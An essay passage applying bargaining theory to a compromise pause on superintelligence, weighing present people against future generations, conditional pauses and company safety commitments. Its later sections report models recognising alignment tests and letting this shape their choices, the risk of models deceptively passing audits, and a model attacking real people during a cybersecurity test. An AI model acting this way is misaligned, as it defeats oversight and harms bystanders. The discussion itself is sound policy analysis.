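The parties can also fail to agree in more than one way. In *Social Contract II*, the economist Ken Binmore (1988) distinguishes the impasse point, which is what the parties get while a dispute continues, from the exit point, which is what they get if one of them leaves for good. In a wage dispute, the impasse is a strike, and exit means the workers find other jobs and the firm hires other people.

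Binmore argues that the impasse point normally belongs in the Nash formula. The exit point only sets a minimum, because nobody will accept less than they could get by leaving. A worker whose best alternative job pays less than the wage on offer gains nothing by threatening to take it. Labour economists have often used the exit point instead. Binmore and Eguia were still criticising this practice almost thirty years later in *Bargaining with Outside Options* (2017).

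The right disagreement point depends on what pushes the parties to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two pressures, impatience and the risk that talks will break down. If the parties mainly fear a sudden breakdown, the natural disagreement point is what would follow it. If they are mainly impatient, it is their situation while talks continue without agreement.

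Suppose governments agreed that nobody would launch superintelligence during talks, but any of them could leave and start a race. If the talks never ended, nobody would ever launch, and Binmore's method takes that outcome as the disagreement point. If the race would lead to a launch at 30% risk, the method gives a wait of 5.8 years, compared with 4.1 years when the race itself is the disagreement point. If leaving led to a launch at only 20% risk, people alive today would reject any wait longer than 1.4 years, so the agreed wait would be 1.4 years. A halt during talks therefore helps the longtermist in both cases, though much less when leaving is relatively safe.

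A halt during the talks also gives the longtermist more bargaining power. In Binmore's account of alternating offers, the more impatient party has less power, and the longtermist has less reason to hurry. In the running example, people alive today die at a rate of 2.5% a year during a halt, while the risk of human extinction is only 0.1% a year. If those rates measured impatience, the longtermist would have 25 times as much weight, and the bargain would move from 5.8 years to about 23. This is only a rough guide, because the model assumes that a deal only loses value with time, whereas here waiting also makes the launch safer. If development continued during the talks, the longtermist would have more reason to settle quickly.

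### Threats that nobody carries out

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from rational bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He objected to letting threats determine where bargaining starts. He considered a threat idle if carrying it out would hurt the person who made it, because a rational person would not do so.

Binmore replies that a threat can shape a deal without anyone carrying it out. Rational parties reach an agreement, but its terms depend on what would have happened without one. But he accepts that the threat has to be credible. Announcing a commitment does not make it binding, and without some way of enforcing it, the other side can ignore any threat that its maker would later regret carrying out.

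Some of the more dramatic threats over AI fail this test. A longtermist government that could block a launch might threaten to block it forever, but nobody should believe the threat, because once talks had failed the government would prefer a launch after 29 years. A person-affecting government with sole control of the technology would also be bluffing if it threatened a reckless launch at 30% risk, because its own citizens would do better if it waited eight months.

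Whichever side controls the launch date can credibly threaten to use the date it prefers, so the two sides end up with that date. A compromise is therefore possible only when neither side is sure of getting its way, as can happen in a race. Each competitor might prefer to go slowly but hurry for fear that the others will launch first, so a rushed launch is a credible danger even if nobody wants one.

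### Forecasts, fairness and rights

Binmore thinks bargaining theory should predict what self-interested people will agree to, and he denies that the Nash solution has any ethical merit. On this approach, the disagreement point is a forecast of what would happen without a deal. Predicting whether companies or governments will accept a pause requires such a forecast, because they will reject a deal that leaves them worse off than having none, however fair its terms.

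A forecast of what would happen without an agreement takes the parties' existing power as given. If a company has made a race more likely by ignoring safety, that affects the terms on which everyone else must bargain. The forecast is also hard to make. Joan Esteban and József Sákovics treat the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, as something that changes with the options still available, so that a series of partial agreements can lead to the final one. A promise not to launch this year might change what each side could expect from a conflict next year, and so the terms of any later deal.

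The coin toss and the worst results on the frontier are arguably fairer starting points, because they ignore who controls the technology. They suit one person who is weighing two moral views and has no reason to favour the more powerful one. They are less useful in negotiations between rivals. If someone is ready to launch today at 20% risk, waiting 10.6 years would reduce the expected remaining life of people alive today from 1,120 years to 1,013. A negotiator acting only for those people would refuse to wait, even if told that the starting point was fair.

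Philosophers who base morality on agreement face the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have called their starting point the state of nature, the original position and the initial bargaining position. Gauthier wanted a starting point free of coercion, and he adapted a condition from John Locke, by way of Robert Nozick, that people may not better their own position by worsening someone else's. As Torek (1994) explains, Gauthier held that complying with a bargain is rational only if its starting point is non-coercive. A party coerced into a deal has a reason to break it as soon as it can.

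For AI, which side this condition favours depends on what counts as worsening someone's position. Launching at 20% risk greatly raises the average person's life expectancy, but it also risks the early death of billions of people who never agreed to it. If only a person's overall prospects matter, the launch makes almost everyone better off, but if people have a right not to have others gamble with their lives, good prospects do not excuse the launch and the condition favours the longtermist.

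Supporters of speed can use the same condition against a moratorium. A dying patient who wants to take the risk, and a developer willing to help, would be better off if nobody stopped them. But a launch would also endanger people who haven't consented, unlike surgery that a patient agrees to for herself. The right against imposed risk is therefore the stronger claim, although a moratorium would still seriously harm the people who die waiting.

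An absolute right of this kind would prohibit driving and air travel, so any workable version has to allow some risk. In the running example, a limit of 5% would permit a launch after 13 years, and a limit of 1% would permit one after 28. Both dates are on the frontier, so under either limit the two sides would agree on the date it permits. A strict limit on imposed risk could therefore lead to a date close to the one the longtermist prefers, without giving any weight to future generations.

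Binmore finds Gauthier's defence of his starting point ad hoc, and doubts that anyone can simply select one. This is a good objection to using a rights baseline as a prediction, but people could still be right to complain when a deal depends on the threat of an illegitimate launch. A forecast of what would happen without a deal is the right baseline for judging whether a deal is possible, while rights are a better guide to whether its terms are just. A four-year wait that the parties accept only because the alternative is a race might be possible but unjust.

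Future people get little direct protection from any of these baselines, because they cannot refuse a deal or threaten anyone. On a person-affecting view, failing to exist does not make them worse off either. In a bargain based on power, their interests count only as far as living people are willing and able to defend them.

### Changing the default before talks begin

Each side can improve its bargaining position by changing what will happen without a deal. Supporters of speed can invest in AI and oppose regulation, so that developers can launch AI without anyone's permission. Supporters of delay can try to pass a moratorium first, so that others must bargain with them to lift it.

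Making a race safer would also shorten the wait that the two sides agree to. If better safety work reduced the risk of a race from 30% to 20%, humanity's chance of survival without a deal would rise from 70% to 80%. But the agreed wait would shrink from 4.1 years to 0.9, and the chance of survival with a deal would fall from 87% to 82%. A longtermist who felt sure of reaching an agreement would have a perverse reason to leave the race dangerous. In the running example, leaving it dangerous would raise humanity's overall chance of survival only if the chance of a deal were above two in three, and it would risk the lives of everyone alive today.

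Supporters of delay who try to change the default could end up with no agreement and a more dangerous race. Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause might draw attention to AI's strategic importance and so intensify competition between countries. An incomplete pause might push development into secret programmes or to less scrupulous developers, and an exemption for national security might shift it towards the military.

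A temporary deal also sets the default for the next round of talks. Binmore and Eguia point out that when legislators can't agree on a budget, the previous one often stays in force, so each year's agreement affects the next year's bargaining. If a four-year pause expired unless governments renewed it, supporters of delay would have to win a new agreement. If it instead continued until governments voted to end it, supporters of speed would have to win that vote, and a minority able to block it could keep the pause in place. Bostrom fears that a moratorium introduced as a brief measure could become permanent in practice. Someone bargaining for people alive today should therefore insist on automatic expiry, even if that means accepting a somewhat longer pause.

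## Is the compromise more than a midpoint?

A critic can say that any intermediate pace merely splits the difference. One view supports a launch in eight months and the other a launch in 29 years, and neither side has a reason to choose a date in between.

This is a good objection to the midpoint of the two dates, 14.8 years. It less obviously applies to the 10.6-year wait that the Nash formula gives when neither view starts with an advantage.

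### Splitting a price and splitting a date

In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) explains compromise using a story from Genesis in which Abraham wants to buy a burial site from Ephron. Suppose the site is worth 450 shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron. Any price in between benefits both, and Margalit calls any such deal an "anemic" compromise. In a fuller, "sanguine" compromise, both sides must give something up, and the proverbial example is meeting halfway, at 325 shekels.

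A midpoint makes sense for a price because one man gains every shekel the other loses. At 325 shekels, each gains 125 of the 250 at stake, the same as his expected gain from a coin toss for the whole amount. Delay is different because its early years remove much more launch risk than the later ones.

The table shows each view's share in the running example, where 0% is the view's worst result on the Pareto frontier and 100% is its best.

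| Way of choosing | Wait | Share for people alive today | Share for the longtermist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the preferred dates | 8 months or 29 years | 50% | 50% |
| Midpoint of the preferred dates | 14.8 years | 58% | 88% |
| Midpoint of the preferred launch risks | 6.8 years | 89% | 56% |
| Nash formula, equal weights | 10.6 years | 75% | 75% |

The midpoint of the dates strongly favours the longtermist, even though it looks even-handed. The midpoint of the launch risks is just as natural a choice, and it favours people alive today about as strongly.

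### Four tests

A principled compromise should pass four tests that an arbitrary one may fail:

- It wastes no gains, which means that it is on the Pareto frontier.
- It doesn't depend on the units in which each view measures value.
- It is stable. Adding options that nobody would choose, or making extreme demands, changes it little or not at all.
- Each side has a reason to accept it, because by its own standards it does better than it would by refusing.

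The first test rules out the coin toss, because any fixed wait between about six and sixteen and a half years is better for both views. It does not rule out the midpoint, which is on the frontier. The midpoint of the dates also happens to be better than the coin toss for both views, but it would not be if the risk of extinction from other causes were 0.01% a year instead of 0.1%. The midpoint would then be a wait of almost 26 years, and people alive today would get only 46% of their range and would prefer the coin toss.

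The midpoint fails the second test, because averaging years and averaging launch risks give different dates. The Nash formula passes it.

The midpoint does badly on the third test because a longtermist can shift it a long way by exaggerating. If she wants to wait 29 years, she could get that date by asking for 57. Her opponent can't exaggerate nearly as much, because the earliest launch anyone can ask for is today, and asking for that would move the midpoint only four months earlier.

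Exaggeration shifts the Nash compromise less than it shifts the midpoint, but it still has an effect. Suppose the longtermist falsely claims to believe that other extinction risk is 0.01% a year, which would make her preferred wait 51 years. The midpoint would grow by 11 years. The Nash wait would grow from 10.6 years to about 14, because her claim changes the worst and best results that the formula starts from. If the disagreement point is instead a race that leads to a launch today at 30% risk, the same false claim lengthens the agreed wait by only about a month. A disagreement point that neither side can change by misstating its wishes is therefore a valuable protection against exaggeration.

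The fourth test is the hardest for the 10.6-year wait to pass. People alive today should accept the wait over a launch today only if that launch would carry a risk above about 28%. A longtermist should accept the wait if humanity's chance of survival without a deal is below 92%. Where both conditions hold, each side has a reason to support the date in between, even if the reasons differ, so the critic is wrong to say that nobody does.

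### Equal shares

Both views get about 75% of their range from the 10.6-year wait. A rival to the Nash formula makes equality of this kind the goal. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that four conditions on how people bargain lead to a single solution, different from Nash's. Let d be a side's value at the disagreement point, and b the best it could get without leaving the other side worse off than at that point. The solution is the option on the frontier at which

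(u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂).

Each side therefore gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.

The two solutions agree on three of Nash's four conditions and differ on the one about removing options. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, describes a problem that Kalai and Smorodinsky found with the Nash solution. When new options let one player get more than before, whatever the other player receives, that player can end up worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution prevents this, but an option that nobody chooses can affect its result by raising the most that one side could get.

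The stability test therefore requires that an unchosen option make no difference and that better opportunities never hurt the side that has them. No solution can meet both requirements along with the other three conditions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the objection that a player's aspirations may properly affect a bargain, and think the objection is about as strong for moral theories as for people.

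This choice hardly matters in the running example. If the disagreement point is each view's worst result on the frontier, both solutions give 10.6 years. Around that date, another year of waiting lowers the result for people alive today by about 4% of their range and raises the longtermist's result by about 4% of its range. The two sides already have equal shares of their ranges there, so moving the date in either direction would lower the product of those shares.

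*A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) provides another test of the result. Nash's conditions can give different answers depending on whether people describe a deal as gains over having no agreement or as sacrifices from an ideal. Any solution that avoids this must lie between the option with the largest total of the two shares and the option that makes the shares equal. In the running example, both options are 10.6 years, so neither side could gain by describing the deal differently.

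The agreement is partly a coincidence. If failed negotiations lead to a race and a launch today at 30% risk, the Nash formula gives a wait of 4.1 years and equal shares give 5.4. If they mean that nobody ever launches, the waits are 5.8 years and almost eight. In the race case, the Nash date gives people alive today 88% of their possible gain and the longtermist 71%, so equalising the shares lengthens the wait. A negotiator can defend either date, because bargaining theory doesn't select just one.

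Rachmilevitch notes that both solutions always give each player at least the average of the disagreement value and that player's best result, which is what the coin toss gives. In a dispute over price, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, neither solution can do better than this. The rise from 50% to 75% measures how much a dispute over dates differs from a dispute over money.

However, giving up equal shares does not make the two sides' losses equal. Waiting 10.6 years instead of eight months reduces the expected remaining life of each person alive today by 108 years. Launching after 10.6 years instead of 29 reduces humanity's chance of survival by almost four percentage points. If survival means an expected 100 trillion future lives, that reduction means losing nearly four trillion of them. A longtermist has no reason to consider these losses equal, so she should accept the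 deal because it is better than what she would otherwise get, not because both sides have given up 25%.

### When the middle is the worst choice

So far we have assumed that every extra year of waiting makes the launch safer. If that is false, an intermediate wait can be worse than either extreme.

Suppose safety research needed five years of preparation before launch risk began to fall by 10% a year. A three-year pause would then leave the risk at 20%. It would cut expected remaining life from 1,120 years to 1,042 and slightly lower humanity's chance of survival because of the danger from other causes. Both sides would therefore prefer launching today to a three-year pause. But a 12-year wait would still be better for both than a coin toss between launching today and waiting the 34 years that the longtermist would now prefer.

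A pause could also do some harm regardless of its length. Suppose any pause added two percentage points to launch risk, perhaps by intensifying a race. A six-month pause would then raise the risk from 20% to 21%, while a 10.6-year pause would still lower it to 8.5%, so the shorter, more moderate pause would be the worse policy.

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several of them involve harm of this kind, which doesn't depend much on the length of the pause:

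- A pause might come too early to be useful, so that people are less willing to pause when it matters.
- Warnings might go unheeded without a catastrophe following, which would discredit the people who gave them.
- Badly designed rules might create "safety theater", adding paperwork without reducing the serious risks.
- Campaigning might radicalise some supporters, or provoke AI companies into closing ranks against safety researchers.

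Other dangers grow with time. Countries might cheat on an agreement or fight over accusations of cheating. A recession might make people more hostile to each other. The world would remain exposed to the harms of existing AI, which better systems might have reduced. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarianism.

Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause in training new systems. When the pause ended, developers could use all these improvements at once, producing a sudden jump in capability. Researchers would have less chance to learn from weaker systems first. A longer pause would allow more time to prepare for the jump, but more unused improvements would build up.

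Bostrom lists what could go wrong without estimating how likely any of it is, and he adds that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research. The list still matters for a compromise because the risks depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates today's leads at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, with a greater risk of bureaucracy and military control. An international prohibition could last longest, with the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

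The safest kind of pause is therefore far too short for a ten-year compromise, and a kind that could last that long is the most likely to go badly wrong. Bostrom suggests a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. That would avoid some of these dangers, but he intends it to provide time to solve critical safety problems just before dangerous systems arrive, not to delay them for a decade.

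### The six-month letter

Some of the people who might have been expected to defend the open letter of March 2023 thought it was a poor compromise. In *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a debate about pausing AI held later that year. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could find nobody to argue for its proposal. Alexander calls the letter "a watered-down compromise" that people signed to show support for one or another of the positions it combined.

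The main objections were about what a six-month pause could achieve. Most participants thought companies would need longer than that to prepare their next large models anyway, so the pause might delay nothing. If it did have an effect, hardware would keep improving, and the companies most concerned about safety would be the most likely to comply and lose ground. Nora Belrose, who argued against any pause, also expected laboratories operating legally to exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, for example by using fewer parameters more efficiently.

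Several participants preferred a pause with a clearer purpose, which would determine its length. A "surgical" pause would come late, like the one Bostrom favours, and would last no longer than the developer's lead. A "regulatory" pause would last until governments had set up an agency to check new models. Alexander points out that nobody may know when dangerous systems are close or how large the developer's lead is.

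The letter is weak evidence against a compromise between the two moral views, because it was mainly a compromise among people who already wanted to slow down. In the running example, delaying the launch itself by six months would be close to what people alive today should want for their own sake. Only the longtermist would be making a real concession, because the delay would reduce launch risk only from 20% to 19%, while waiting 29 years would raise the chance of survival by 16 percentage points.

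The debate also suggests that a better compromise between values would not have satisfied everyone. David Manheim, one of the participants, was convinced afterwards that most of the disagreements were about predictions. People who expected researchers to solve alignment opposed a pause, and he thought most of the pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

### Is a pause like a checkerboard law?

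In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument against splitting the difference on moral questions. He imagined a parliament divided over abortion that makes it a crime only for women born in even years. He called such laws "checkerboard" and thought almost everyone would reject them.

It is surprisingly hard to explain what is wrong with these laws, since each side gets part of what it wants, and someone who thinks abortion is murder should prefer a law that prevents half of the murders to one that prevents none. Dworkin argued that such laws violate integrity, the requirement that a state act on a single, coherent set of principles towards everyone. Westmoreland argues that other principles can also condemn their unequal treatment. On both accounts, the laws are wrong because they treat people differently for a reason that neither side believes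 in.

A single launch date for everyone does not have this fault. It separates people who die just before the launch from people who live to see it, but so would any other date, including the ones each side prefers. People also accept somewhat arbitrary numbers in speed limits and voting ages, where the law has to draw a line somewhere.

Some pauses would be much more like a checkerboard. A law might stop civilian laboratories and exempt military ones, or stop a large model and allow an equally dangerous one that needs less computing power. Legislators might agree to such exemptions to win votes. Both moral views give reasons to object, because a launch by an exempt developer would endanger everyone while the others waited.

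Dworkin might still object that a ten-year wait follows from no coherent view about future generations. In *The Spirit of Compromise* (2012), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson accept that laws made by compromise often fit no single principle, but argue that refusing such laws protects the status quo, which may be worse by everyone's principles. This is a strong reply if the alternative to compromise is a dangerous race, but a weak one if one side would be content with what happens without a compromise.

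Even supporters of compromise set limits. Margalit argues that people should reject a "rotten" compromise whatever the consequences. According to the magazine Commonweal, he defines this as one that would "establish or maintain regimes of cruelty and humiliation". A ten-year wait does not meet this definition, but a pause that depended on a global police state might. Alexander considers the worry about a police state silly, because treaties usually fail when countries don't sign them or the terms don't work.

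Margalit's main example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France compromised with Hitler at the expense of Czechoslovakia, which was not a party to it. He thinks the agreement was rotten because of who signed it, and that similar terms with a decent German government might not have been. But a deal can be unfair to absent people without being rotten. People who are already dying have the most to lose from a ten-year wait, and a negotiator who speaks for the average person alive today could agree to the wait without asking them.

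## Can a pause that depends on evidence satisfy both views?

A wait of 10.6 years is a reasonable compromise only if launch risk is about 20% today. If it were 5%, people would die waiting for a small improvement in safety. If it were 50%, launching after the wait would still have a 16% chance of killing everyone. A conditional pause would instead end when the evidence showed that the risk was low enough, however long that took.

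### One rule for optimists and pessimists

Two negotiators can agree on when superintelligence may be launched without agreeing on how risky it is now. Suppose their rule is that nobody may launch it until the risk is below 6.5%, the level it reaches after 10.6 years in the running example. Both expect safety research to reduce the risk by 10% a year. The one who thinks the risk is already 5% expects no pause, while the one who thinks it is 50% expects a pause of about 19 years.

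The rule also suits someone who can't tell which estimate is right. The table is based on the assumptions that the two estimates are equally likely to be true and that evaluators can measure the risk accurately.

| Policy | Expected remaining life of people alive today | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Launch once the risk is below 6.5% | 1,076 years | 93% |
| Wait 10.6 years whatever the risk | 987 years | 90% |
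| Wait 16 years whatever the risk | 904 years | 93% |

The rule gives people alive today more expected life than any fixed date would, because they wait only if the risk is high. A longtermist would need a fixed wait of 16 years to get the same chance of survival.

However, the negotiators agree partly because they expect different results, and one of them will eventually be disappointed. That negotiator will then have a reason to dispute the measurements or abandon the deal.

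### How low is low enough?

A conditional pause deals with disagreement about the facts, but the two views still differ on how much risk to accept. The earlier timing formula for people alive today implies that they should launch once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The longtermist formula gives a threshold of d/(d + r).

In the running example, these thresholds are about 19% and 0.9%. If everyone agreed that the risk was 10%, a representative of people alive today would launch at once, and a longtermist would wait another 22 years. No evidence about AI could show that the compromise of 6.5% is the right number.

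Both thresholds also depend on r, the rate at which launch risk falls, so a limit that suits one rate can be badly wrong for another. If the risk fell by 1% a year, the thresholds would be 69% for the person-affecting view and 9% for the longtermist view. A limit of 6.5% would then keep the pause in place for 112 years, by which time almost everyone alive today would be dead. Even a longtermist would have preferred to launch after 79 years. If the risk fell by 50% a year, the thresholds would be 3.4% and 0.1%, and the same limit would end the pause too early for both views.

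The parties could instead agree to end the pause when another year of waiting would reduce the risk by less than a certain amount. That would prevent a century of waiting for tiny gains. But evaluators would then have to forecast safety progress as well as measure the current risk.

### A model in which tests decide

Bostrom has modelled a launch decision that depends on test results. The model has four parts:

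- When a capable system first exists, nobody knows how dangerous it is. Its launch risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and each value is equally likely.
- Safety research then reduces the risk, quickly at first and slowly later.
- Each time research has removed another fifth of the remaining risk, developers test the system. The chance that it fails is equal to its launch risk at that moment.
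- After each test, developers update their estimate of the risk using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. They then either launch or keep working, depending on which is better for people alive today.

The average risk is 50% at the start and 40% by the first test. The estimate then falls to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails.

Bostrom compared this policy with the best fixed pause developers could choose under the same uncertainty but without tests. Testing improved the expected result, in some scenarios by bringing the launch forward and in others by making it safer. Systems launched early if they kept passing and later if they kept failing. In most cases the expected delay was short but not zero, and developers typically launched within a year or two unless the system had started out very dangerous.

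The improvements were small in percentage terms. Bostrom attributes this to his assumptions, which make the tests infrequent and not very sensitive. The tests can distinguish a "clearly terrible" system from one that is "not obviously terrible", but usually not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Real tests might be more useful because researchers could also learn from them what to fix.

Tests like these would help people alive today much more than they would help longtermists. Suppose safety research follows the burst of progress described earlier, and a system passes every test. The estimated risk falls below 19% at the second test, after about seven months, and below 6.5% at the fourth, after six years. It takes almost 80 years to fall below 0.9%, which is longer than even a longtermist should wait when safety research has become so slow.

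Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. The record of AI companies is some evidence of how likely that is.

### What happened to company commitments

Companies have experimented with "if-then" commitments, in which they promise a certain response if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted AI capabilities into levels and listed the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which would have required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of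 more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

This policy had some effect. One of its triggers was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's most powerful models have reached that level, and the company now runs them with stricter protections. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic credits the scaling policy with helping to get those protections built.

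Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

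Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the trigger with regular risk reports, outside reviews and a public roadmap of safety goals. The goals have target dates, which the company can change. By early May, Anthropic had moved the deadline for one security project from May to September to work on another it considered more urgent. It had also issued four more versions of the policy by July.

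Another trigger concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records that the company revised this threshold too. On 5 November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

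Five days later, in an amended S-1 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the company had already dropped its commitment to pause, meeting the threshold did not require it to stop.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word in February, and that some conclude no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary flexibility.

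The episode is strong evidence against relying on one company's promise, but weaker evidence against a joint agreement. Anthropic's main excuse was that its rivals had not bound themselves, which a joint agreement would remove. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that a pause by one company would mainly change which company led. It adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic's own policy had no outside adjudicator, since the company judged whether it had met the conditions and could rewrite them.

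Companies sometimes slow down without a written trigger. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. This shows evidence can affect the pace of development, but a negotiator can't rely on a response whose timing and length the companies choose.

### Can anyone measure launch risk?

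A limit of 6.5% is useful only if someone can estimate the risk as a number, and published assessments mostly use words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic's rating was "low". Neither description shows whether the risk is above or below 6.5%.

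In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

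Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report, but its reasoning is important for a conditional pause. The main reason for thinking that today's models are safe is that their capabilities are limited, and that reason would no longer apply when a superintelligence is launched.

Capability tests can also become too easy. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder ones. A pause trigger based on such a test would stop working once models exceeded what the test could measure.

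A different problem with alignment tests is that a model may recognise them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A companion paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, finds that many of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

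Leike thought that awareness of being tested explained little of the improvement in Anthropic's 2025 models, but it may matter more now. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and judged that in 43% of them, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, an omission that cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

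An AI system that suspects it is being tested might still behave as it would elsewhere, so these figures don't prove that the audits are wrong, but they do make a good result less informative. In Bostrom's model, three consecutive passes lower the estimated risk to 8.5%. If systems could deceptively pass half of the tests they would otherwise fail, three passes would lower it only to 17%. If they could deceptively pass all of them, the results would provide no information, and the estimate would be 26%, lowered only by the safety research.

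Bad test results remain informative. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks nothing is real.

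Tests are therefore better at showing that a system is dangerous than that it is safe, so it is easier to write a rule for starting a pause than for ending one. Cotra, who is even more pessimistic, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. She also thinks that people are discussing how to verify safety claims before companies have made any that outsiders could check.

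### Who has to prove what?

If the evidence is often inconclusive, much depends on whether the default is to launch or to wait. Suppose a system is ready to launch, and its launch risk is either 1% or 50%. Ten more years of research would leave the risk at 1% in either case. With the running example's other figures, launching now is better for people alive today if the system is at least 57% likely to be the safer kind, while a longtermist should launch now only if that probability is at least 98%.

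The two views imply different standards of evidence, much as civil and criminal trials have different standards of proof. They differ because ten unnecessary years of pause would deprive people alive today of about a fifth of their expected remaining life, but would reduce humanity's chance of survival by only about one percentage point. Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

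A longtermist will want the pause to continue until developers prove that a launch is safe, but that proof may never come. Bostrom thinks a rule that permits a launch once a system meets safety standards is better in theory than a ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify sensible criteria precisely enough. He also compares a decision-maker who keeps postponing the launch to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today".

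Even a small chance that the pause never ends matters to people alive today. Suppose that without a deal, a race would lead to a launch today at 30% risk, and that with a deal, the pause would last 10.6 years if it ended at all. People alive today should reject the deal if the pause has more than a 3.4% chance of lasting forever, while a longtermist should accept it at up to a 24% chance.

The opposite rule would end the pause on a fixed date unless somebody proved that a launch was too dangerous. That would protect people alive today from an endless wait, but developers, who have the best access to their own systems, would have little reason to look for evidence that could delay a launch.

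It makes more sense to put the burden of proof on developers at first and move it to supporters of delay after a set time. For the first 20 years, for example, developers might have to show that the risk is below 6.5%. After that, the pause would end unless supporters of delay showed that continuing it was worthwhile. This deadline would make no difference to the two negotiators who put the risk at 5% and 50%, because even the pessimist expects the pause to end after about 19 years.

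The deadline would matter if safety research turned out to be slow. For example, launch risk could start at 20% and fall by only 1% a year, and nobody might make a case for continuing the pause after 20 years.

| Rule | Wait | Expected remaining life of people alive today | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch only below 6.5% | 112 years | 118 years | 84% |
| The same, with a 20-year deadline | 20 years | 726 years | 82% |

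In this case, a longtermist gives up little by accepting the deadline, and people alive today gain a great deal from it. She would give up more if research were about to make rapid progress when the deadline arrived, but she would also have the strongest case for an extension then.

### Who decides, and how each side could cheat

Someone still has to judge whether the evidence meets the standard. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small for the job, that its staff have close social ties to AI companies and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

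Some of this is hard to deny. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, because they wrote it before that arrangement applied to their work. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even evaluators with full access and freedom to publish have no power to start or end a pause. A government regulator could have that power, and several bills before the US Congress would create one.

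Whoever decides will face pressure from both sides. In the running example, people alive today gain from early approval once the risk is below 19%, even if the agreed limit is 6.5%. Developers who want to launch sooner could train their systems to do well on the specific tests used for approval, keep awkward results confidential or argue that a new system falls outside the rule. They could also lobby to change the threshold as the risk approached it.

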